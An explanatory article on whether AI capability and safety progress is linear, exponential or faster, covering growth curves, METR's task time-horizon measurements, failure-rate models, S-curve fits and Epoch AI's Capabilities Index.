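# Whether progress in AI capabilities and safety is linear or exponential, and what sets its rate

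## What linear, exponential and faster-than-exponential progress mean

The rate of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is how quickly AI systems gain capability, meaning what they can do as far as tests reveal. Researchers disagree about whether AI improves by about the same amount each year, by the same multiple each year, or by a multiple that itself grows. They also disagree about whether methods for making AI systems safe improve at a similar speed. The shape of progress affects how long people have to adapt. If AI improves by a steady amount, the next two years will bring about as much change as the last two, whereas if it doubles every two years, they will bring as much as all the years before them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, considers a slowdown, a continuation at current rates and a dramatic acceleration all plausible up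 to 2030.

### Four shapes of growth

In linear progress, the measured quantity rises by the same amount in each period. In exponential progress, it grows by the same factor in each period, so the time it takes to double (its doubling time) stays constant. In superexponential progress, the factor grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. An S-curve looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The numbers in this table are made up, and all four columns start at 10.

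| Year | Linear (adds 10 a year) | Exponential (doubles every year) | Superexponential (doubles, then triples, then quadruples, and so on) | S-curve (ceiling of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 35 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 240 | 59 |
| 4 | 50 | 160 | 1,200 | 91 |
| 5 | 60 | 320 | 7,200 | 125 |
| 6 | 70 | 640 | 50,400 | 154 |

After one year the columns are too close to tell apart. After two, the S-curve still lies between the linear and the exponential column. By year 6 the largest number is 720 times the smallest. The S-curve makes its biggest yearly gain between years 4 and 5, when it passes half of its ceiling. Growth is close to linear around this point, called the inflection point. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* objects to commentators who say "exponential" when they mean an S-curve, because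 an S-curve, unlike an exponential, has a finite ceiling.

The shape of each column on a chart depends on the vertical axis. On an ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, the linear column makes a straight line, while the exponential and superexponential columns both curve upwards and look much alike. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 takes up as much room as the step from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth makes a straight line on this axis, and the slope is its growth rate. Superexponential growth still bends upwards, linear growth climbs ever more gently, and the S-curve starts out nearly straight before it flattens. A logarithmic axis is therefore better for telling exponential from superexponential growth, though it also makes an enormous rise look gentle.

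One short equation covers most of these cases. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the speed at which a quantity A grows as

dA/dt = kAʳ

where k is a constant and r sets how strongly the level already reached affects further growth. If r is 0, the level makes no difference and growth is linear. If r is 1, the gain is proportional to the level and growth is exponential. Values between 0 and 1 produce curves that speed up all the time and are still slower than any exponential; r = ½, for instance, gives quadratic growth, the pattern 1, 4, 9, 16. So an upward bend on an ordinary chart is not enough to establish exponential growth. To get an S-curve from the exponential case, one subtracts a term, kA²/K, that is tiny at first and cancels all growth once A reaches the ceiling K.

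If r is above 1, the solution reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen, because some limit would stop it first. Growth can also be superexponential and remain finite at every date. For example, a quantity could grow by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on forever.

### One history, several curves

The same improvement in a chess program can be linear, exponential or S-shaped, depending on the quantity measured. Chess players have an Elo rating, calculated from their results, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to ten-to-one odds of winning. If a program starts 400 points below a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year, its rating rises linearly. Its odds of winning grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year, from one to ten at the start to even after four years, ten to one after eight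 and a hundred to one after twelve. Its share of decisive games won follows an S-curve, rising from 9% to 50%, 91% and 99% at the same points. Ord points out that papers describe chess programs as improving "only linearly" because Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and that the same papers could have reported exponential progress.

The blog post *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) retracts an earlier conclusion that the field was slowing down, which was based on accuracy rising by fewer percentage points each year. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it has to flatten out near the top however fast the software improves. Suppose a program's error rate falls from 16% to 8%, then 4%, then 2%. Its accuracy rises by eight points, then four, then two, but its error rate halves each time, which is steady progress on a logarithmic scale.

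Whether AI progress is exponential therefore depends on the quantity being measured. General capability has no natural unit like the metre or the second, so people can reasonably measure it by different quantities.

### How developers make and test a model

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers build them in stages. The first large stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict what comes next in an immense collection of text, and often of images and sound. After each error, an algorithm adjusts the connections to make similar errors smaller. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

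Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers or completed tasks. The reward may reflect human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check of the result. Many recent models have learned this way to work through intermediate steps before they answer. These reasoning models, common since late 2024, do more calculation each time someone uses them, so their performance depends on computing power during use as well as during training.

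Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training or running a model takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), and people in the industry also use "compute" loosely to mean the chips themselves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as the percentage of programming problems that a model solves. Most benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, the same limit that makes image-recognition accuracy level off.

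### Inputs, test scores, usefulness and safety

Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things. Some track inputs such as money, compute and the number of researchers. These are the easiest to count, but a company can double its spending without doubling anything a user would notice. Others track performance on tests. Most people want to know how useful AI is in real work, meaning how much faster, cheaper or better a job gets done. Safety is a fourth quantity, and a system can become more capable and more useful without becoming any safer.

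Steady gains on a test can produce a sudden gain in usefulness. The post *Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* makes this point about jobs that consist of many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job, it finishes a job of 100 steps about 37% of the time. Raise the figure for one step to 99.9% and it finishes about 90% of such jobs. A benchmark of single steps would register an improvement of less than one percentage point. (Real workers, and some AI systems, notice and repair mistakes, which softens the effect.)

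A model can also be less useful than its test scores suggest. Pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system performs in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". A model may have trained on the test questions, and a narrow set of tidy tasks leaves out the unfamiliar software and unusual problems of a real workplace.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in the 2025 essay *Three Observations* of "exponentially increasing" investment, "linearly increasing" intelligence, and social and economic value that rises superexponentially with that intelligence. Someone who agreed with all of this could call AI progress linear, exponential or superexponential, depending on which of the three they meant.

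Measuring safety means measuring how often a system does harm or departs from what its developers intended, and how well people can detect it when it does. A safety technique is any method that reduces these failures or helps detect them, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or searching for hidden faults in its behaviour. Here too, inputs differ from results, so doubling the number of safety researchers or published papers need not halve the number of failures.

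### The main accounts of the rate

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) projects that gains in AI capabilities will compound. It starts from a doubling time of seven months and calculates that systems will become more than three times as capable each year and a thousand times as capable within six years. Researchers had estimated that doubling time for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, so the projection holds only if a task twice as long demands twice the capability.

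Others see roughly linear gains that require exponentially growing inputs. If every tenfold increase in compute adds five points to a score, and developers increase compute tenfold every two years, then the score rises by five points every two years. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* finds this relation in a chart of a model's accuracy on competition mathematics. The points lie on a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. On this account, progress stays steady only as long as inputs keep growing exponentially. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, leaves open whether exponentially growing compute produces linear growth in capability, exponential growth, or something in between.

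Another view focuses on bottlenecks, which are inputs or steps that limit overall progress however much the others improve. AI research needs chips, ideas, data and time for experiments, so when one becomes plentiful, the scarcest of the others sets the pace. Overall progress can therefore stay steady even when a single input improves greatly. The forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts an S-curve. It lists five constraints (compute, algorithms, data, the slowness of scientific discovery and the unpredictability of the world) and argues that any one of them is enough to end exponential growth. Readers replied that this doesn't establish where growth would level off, and one of them expected that to happen only far above human ability.

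S-curves can also combine into growth that looks exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) propose in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that pretrained models and the later training in reasoning each follow an S-curve, and that the two multiply each other's effect. As the first levels off, the second drives further growth. Growth looks continuous as long as new techniques arrive in time, and stops when they don't.

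The most dramatic forecasts depend on a feedback loop in which each generation of AI speeds up research on the next, so the growth rate itself rises. Genewein and colleagues regard this loop as the one factor that could in principle make capability grow faster than exponentially. They also expect frictions to slow growth eventually, producing an S-shaped curve, though nobody yet knows at what point.

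Several of these views are compatible. Inputs might grow exponentially and test scores linearly for some years, until AI does enough of the research to speed up both. A bottleneck might later slow them again. A claim about the shape of progress therefore needs to specify both the quantity being measured and the period it covers.

Whether safety keeps pace with capability is harder to settle, because the two have no common unit in which to compare their rates. Suppose that each year developers halve the share of dangerous requests that a model answers, while the damage that one such answer can do triples. The safety technique improves exponentially, but the expected damage still grows by 50% each year. Ord thinks the feedback loop would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as technical safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's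 ability to understand and respond. AI may help safety researchers too, but if it doubled the speed of their work and quadrupled the speed of capability work, safety techniques would improve faster than they do today and still fall behind.

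## The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a research nonprofit, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish. A one-hour task takes a skilled person about an hour, however long an AI model spends on it. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), partly because models now reach the top of ordinary benchmarks quickly, whereas tasks can in principle always get longer. Many projections of AI progress use the paper's seven-month doubling time for task length.

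### How METR measures a time horizon

The original study used 170 tasks, nearly all involving software. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia took about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

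METR first recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timed them on tasks. For many of the tasks, it paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing quickly. The study used more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if two successful attempts took one hour and four hours, the task's length would be two hours.

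AI models then try the same tasks about eight times each, with the same tools as the people had. Software scores each attempt, and METR converts the score into a plain success or failure. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which describes how the probability of success p falls as the human time t rises:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

METR fits h and β to the model's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

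Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of around 15 minutes. Those two numbers imply a β close to 1, which makes the odds of success roughly h divided by t. The model would have odds of four to one in its favour on a 15-minute task, even odds on a one-hour task and four to one against on a four-hour task.

A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours may consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR calls work a thousand-hour task only if people cannot easily split it up, such as debugging a complex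 system where each repair reveals the next fault. A thousand one-hour problems would not count, because a thousand people could each solve one.

### The estimates from 2025 to late 2026

Kwa and colleagues plotted horizons on a logarithmic axis against release dates. The points from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 lay close to a straight line, which means that horizons grew roughly exponentially. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon was about a fifth as long but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 213 days. The trend may have been faster among models released in 2024, but there were too few to be sure.

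METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) uses a larger set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first set. It found that the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but much faster for recent models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

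A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) a year. That factor is about 3.3 for a doubling time of seven months and about 10 for a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times |
| March 2025 | 2024 only | 104 days | 11 times |
| January 2026 | 2019 to late 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
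| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | public models to late 2026 | about 110 days | 10 times |

Growth has clearly been faster in recent years than over the whole period since 2019. It is much less clear that growth is still speeding up, since the November figure shows slower growth than the January figure for models since 2024. The choice of tasks also affects the result. For models since 2023, METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and its new tasks gave 131 days. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

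The forum post *METR Time Horizons* also put recent growth at about tenfold a year, but said the speed-up could be an artefact of the tasks METR chose. It predicted that the pace would fall back to a doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had sped up progress by rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning, which they could not keep doing once it took up a sizeable share of their total compute. The November estimate shows no return to seven months so far, although a trend line fitted to several years of models would be slow to show one.

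### Failure rates and exponential growth

A simple model of failure explains how unspectacular improvements can produce these doublings. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) runs the same risk of ruining the task in every minute, counted in human time. If the risk is 1% a minute, the agent completes 99% of one-minute tasks and 90% of ten-minute tasks. It completes half of the tasks that last 69 minutes, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 69 times is almost exactly one half. Each agent has a half-life, much as a radioactive substance does. With a small failure rate λ, the half-life is approximately

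T = ln 2 / λ

so halving the risk to 0.5% a minute doubles the horizon, to 138 minutes.

If developers halve the failure rate every seven months, the horizon doubles every seven months, so steady proportional cuts in the failure rate appear as exponential growth. A linear fall in the failure rate would look superexponential on METR's chart. Lowering the rate from 1% per minute to 0.8%, 0.6%, 0.4% and 0.2% lengthens the horizon from 69 minutes to 86, 115, 173 and 346, and one more cut of the same size would make it infinite.

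Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data well, and suggested that this is because longer tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) provides some support from a different set of tests on nine models. Success fell as the number of steps grew on every task that was not trivial for the model. How quickly it fell depended heavily on the kind of task. It fell fastest on cipher tasks, where a single wrong edit spoils every later step even if the model reasons perfectly from then on.

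Many real mistakes can be fixed, however, and newer models are better at fixing them. Kwa and colleagues read through failed attempts and found that in 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work. o1, one of the first reasoning models, did this in 2 of 32 failures.

Ord no longer thinks that the rate is constant. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Ord now believes that the risk falls as a task goes on, after later analyses fitted a more flexible formula in which the share of successes at length t is

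S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

Here s sets the time scale. The risk of failure per minute is constant if κ is 1 and declines over time if κ is below 1. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. The gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons is also evidence that the risk declines. A constant failure rate would make the 50% horizon 3.1 times the 80% horizon, but METR found a ratio of about four for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about five for models in general.

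Proportional cuts in error still produce exponential growth when the risk of failure declines during a task, and each cut lengthens the horizon more than it would if the risk were constant. If κ is 0.7, halving the risk throughout the task multiplies the horizon by 2.7 instead of 2.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* also argues that the apparent decline may be an illusion, because METR's data mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose that half of the tasks carry a constant risk of 4% a minute and the other half 0.5%. As the tasks get longer, a growing share of the successes comes from the easy half. When pooled, the tasks seem to carry a risk of about 2% a minute over the first ten minutes and only 0.7% during the second hour, though the risk does not fall in any individual task. Results pooled over many tasks cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

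The difference matters to anyone who needs reliable work. With a constant failure rate, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. If κ is 0.7, that falls to less than four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects them to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends agree closely.

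### What a tenfold step is worth

On a logarithmic chart, the step from 3 minutes to 30 looks equal to the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. They estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 models as well as from human times. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model that could manage three-minute tasks was therefore already close to managing half-hour ones, but needed to improve far more to manage five-hour ones. The growth from GPT-4's few minutes to half an hour was thus a smaller improvement than it appears on the chart.

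Nguyen and Fithian accept that horizons have grown exponentially. They also gave every model an ability score on a scale where, as with Elo ratings in chess, each extra point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. After rescaling, the scores were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizon estimates. So ability measured this way has risen roughly linearly while the horizon has risen exponentially. Test results alone are not enough to determine whether task length or its logarithm is the better measure of capability.

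### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite way to check the answer. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes how people on social media often treat the chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the office workforce. METR agrees that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do all jobs. It thinks a better comparison is with a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

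To measure how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty, limited resources and the need to coordinate with others in real time. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For tasks of a given length, each additional point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. But the trend over time was the same for tidier and messier tasks. On tasks of under an hour, success rates for both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

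They also tested models on real problems from METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to solve them as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as expected from their horizons based on the contractors' times, but worse than expected based on the maintainers'. A model's horizon on the same work can therefore be several times longer or shorter, depending on whom METR times.

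These checks suggest that messiness shortens the horizon without changing how fast it grows. METR has also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differ widely in length between fields. But even the messier half of METR's tasks was tidier than ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that task lengths measured on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter and grow more slowly.

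### Few human timings and few long tasks

It is hard to get reliable measurements of how long people take to complete tasks, especially long ones. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks lack a valid measurement, usually because too few people succeeded, and that METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, only five have a measured time.

METR treats each human time as exact and ignores failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reran METR's analysis while varying these choices, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% every time. The horizons themselves were less certain. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

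The two results differ so much because the chart's axis is logarithmic. If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too short by the same factor, so all the points sit too low by the same distance and the slope of the line through them doesn't change. A model listed at ten hours might actually belong at 23, or at a little over four if the human times are too long instead, but the doubling time is still seven months.

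Only an error that changes with task length can alter the slope. Kwa and colleagues found one when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for which annotators had estimated how long humans would take. The annotators underestimated the times for the easiest problems most. This made older models look weaker than they were and probably helped to shorten the doubling time, which was about 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR's data may have a similar error. If METR assigned its strongest people to its hardest tasks, the recorded times for the longest tasks would be too short, and true growth would be faster than reported. Testing this requires data that METR has not released.

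The newest estimates are especially uncertain because there are too few long tasks. METR can estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time only if the model fails enough tasks, and the best models had begun to solve nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, warned against taking the number literally. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% horizon had not risen as sharply, and suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates. By May, METR's website described all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

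The harder tasks of November 2026 extend the range but add a new uncertainty. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty for AI might not rise with human time in the same way among longer tasks. Difficulty could level off again over some range of task lengths, which models would get through quickly, or it could rise steeply and slow them down.

### S-curves fitted to the same data

The points on METR's chart could also lie on an S-curve. Ge and colleagues fitted one to the horizons of the 15 models that had led the field from 2019 to November 2025. It matched them more closely than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. If the S-curve is right, growth began to slow at its inflection point on 6 June 2025.

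The comparison of errors favours the S-curve more than it should. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the raw length of the horizon, so a 20-minute error on a three-hour horizon counts for far more than a tenfold error on GPT-2's. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so errors of the same ratio count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible and say that the data alone can't rule out either account.

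METR replies that it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and that an S-curve fitted only to its early part is unstable, because tiny changes in the data can move the ceiling enormously. Later results support this warning. The proposed S-curve reached its halfway point in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of between one and a half and two hours on METR's original tasks, so horizons should have levelled off at around three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was released only months later, and even the bottom of the confidence interval for its horizon is above that.

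The broader hypothesis, that one technique takes over as another levels off, has not been ruled out. Ge and colleagues fitted separate S-curves for pretrained models and for reasoning, and put the inflection points at November 2024 and June 2026. The second date was still in the future when they published, and it depends on the same kind of fit that had placed the first curve's ceiling too low. A ceiling may still exist, but its height is very hard to estimate from horizons that have not yet come near it.

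### Tasks that call for judgement

The time horizon is also limited to work with a clear measure of success, so METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. But on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

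One explanation for the difference is that training by reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer at once, as it can in programming and mathematics. It may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and people may still disagree afterwards. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued for more realistic tests, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

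Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Such tasks make up much of a researcher's work, including choosing which experiments to run, but we can't calculate a doubling time to compare with the 3.6 months from a count of zero useful designs.

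## Indices that pool many benchmarks, and the problem of scale

Most of METR's tasks involve software, and METR has to pay skilled people to time them. Another way to follow AI over several years is to pool the results of existing benchmarks. A single benchmark is useful only briefly because models tend to reach the top of it within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model one score for general capability.

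### How the index works

The index uses item response theory, a set of statistical methods for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The expected score is 50% when C equals D, and the slope sets how quickly it changes as C moves away from D. WeirdML, a coding benchmark, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, are equally difficult on this scale but have very different slopes.

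| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A steep benchmark distinguishes well between models of similar capability, but only over a narrow range. Models far below that range score near 0%, and models far above it score near 100%.

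Epoch AI estimates every model's capability together with every benchmark's difficulty and slope, looking for values that reproduce all the known scores. The calculation doesn't use release dates or compute, so it doesn't force capability to rise steadily over time.

The index can span many years because some models have informative scores on both older and newer benchmarks. Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.2, and one model scores 88% on the old one and 12% on the new one. By the formula, the model is 10 points above the old benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the new one's, so the new benchmark is 20 points harder. A 2026 model that scores 50% on the new benchmark is therefore 20 points more capable than a 2023 model that scored 50% on the old one, even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

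The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The expected scores would not change if we added 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian method. It now starts from a wide range of possible values for each quantity, narrows the range using the benchmark scores, and reports the average and an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch made the change to better justify its estimates of uncertainty and to compare models directly. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus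 5.5, and a 99% probability for the same comparison with Claude Fable 5.1. For models stronger than GPT-4, the switch changed scores by only about one point on average.

The new method cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticises the index for depending on this choice. The formula makes this dependence plausible. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a model expected to score 99% is 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one expected to score 99.9% is 35 points above.

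### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best ECI score had risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162. At 14 points a year, the record would have reached about 168 by November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. Bogaart and colleagues note that this score is above trend but is only one data point.

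The same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of success. In the formula, each additional ECI point multiplies a model's odds on a benchmark by e^α. Fourteen points would multiply the odds by about 3 on a benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's, and by about 19 on one with a slope as steep as ARC-AGI's.

A steady rise in the index would also imply exponential growth in task length. According to Epoch AI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was new. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's recent estimates.

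A single score hides differences between fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 on software engineering. The choice of benchmarks can therefore change both which model ranks first and the trend over time. Anthropic's internal version of the index showed a sudden jump in spring 2026 that outside estimates on Epoch AI's scale did not show. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version includes more coding and agentic tasks.

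### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most careful attempt to find out whether progress has sped up. It uses four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks, ranging from competition problems to the much harder FrontierMath
- an index of results on WeirdML alone.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the measure, t is time and the other letters are constants.

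| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | constant within each group |
| Piecewise line | one line, or a line with one bend | changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | rises ever more gently |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | rises by a steady amount |
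| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | rises by a steady factor |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at time t₀ |

METR's horizons are already logarithms here, so the single line stands for exponential growth in task length and the exponential curve for superexponential growth.

A flexible curve can match past results closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later results. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the results up to June 2024 and compared the curve's predictions with the scores of later models. It then added the next result, fitted the curves again and repeated the comparison until it had used all the data. The main test was the average error over the six months after each cut-off.

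Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with four versions of the data and reached the same broad conclusions each time. One version contained only models that had set a record, and another contained only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available score day by day, and one of these was designed so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

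Progress sped up on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. The reasoning split predicted these three measures best overall, with reasoning models starting ahead of other models and then improving roughly two to three times as fast. But several upward-bending curves predicted individual measures almost as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The comparison gives good evidence of a speed-up but much weaker evidence about whether the pace changed once or is still rising. A single change would leave the ECI growing linearly and task length growing exponentially, both faster than before. If the pace is still rising, task length is growing superexponentially.

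It also can't show that reasoning itself caused the change, because in the same few months developers began using much more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer.

WeirdML was the exception, since a single line best predicted progress on it. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, which would explain why progress there did not speed up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

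The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both, and both suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. WeirdML only partly fits this warning, because it can also be scored automatically.

### Why the units are in doubt

These comparisons assume that a point means the same thing everywhere on the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale, meaning a scale with equal steps. Celsius is an interval scale, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is as large an increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. School marks are not. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to conclude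 that she is 50% better.

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the logistic formula creates this equality. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, rises from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% are each one unit under the formula. Nobody has established that these improvements are equally large in any other sense.

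A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fits the benchmark results about as well as the logistic curve does. Lewis thinks the choice between them mostly affects the gaps between individual models and leaves the overall trend much the same. Even replacing every ECI score with the model's rank changes little, since scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97.

Lewis objects more strongly to the assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape and differs only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the results determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. One could then stretch the upper part of the scale and compress the lower part, turning a steady rise into an acceleration, and still fit the data.

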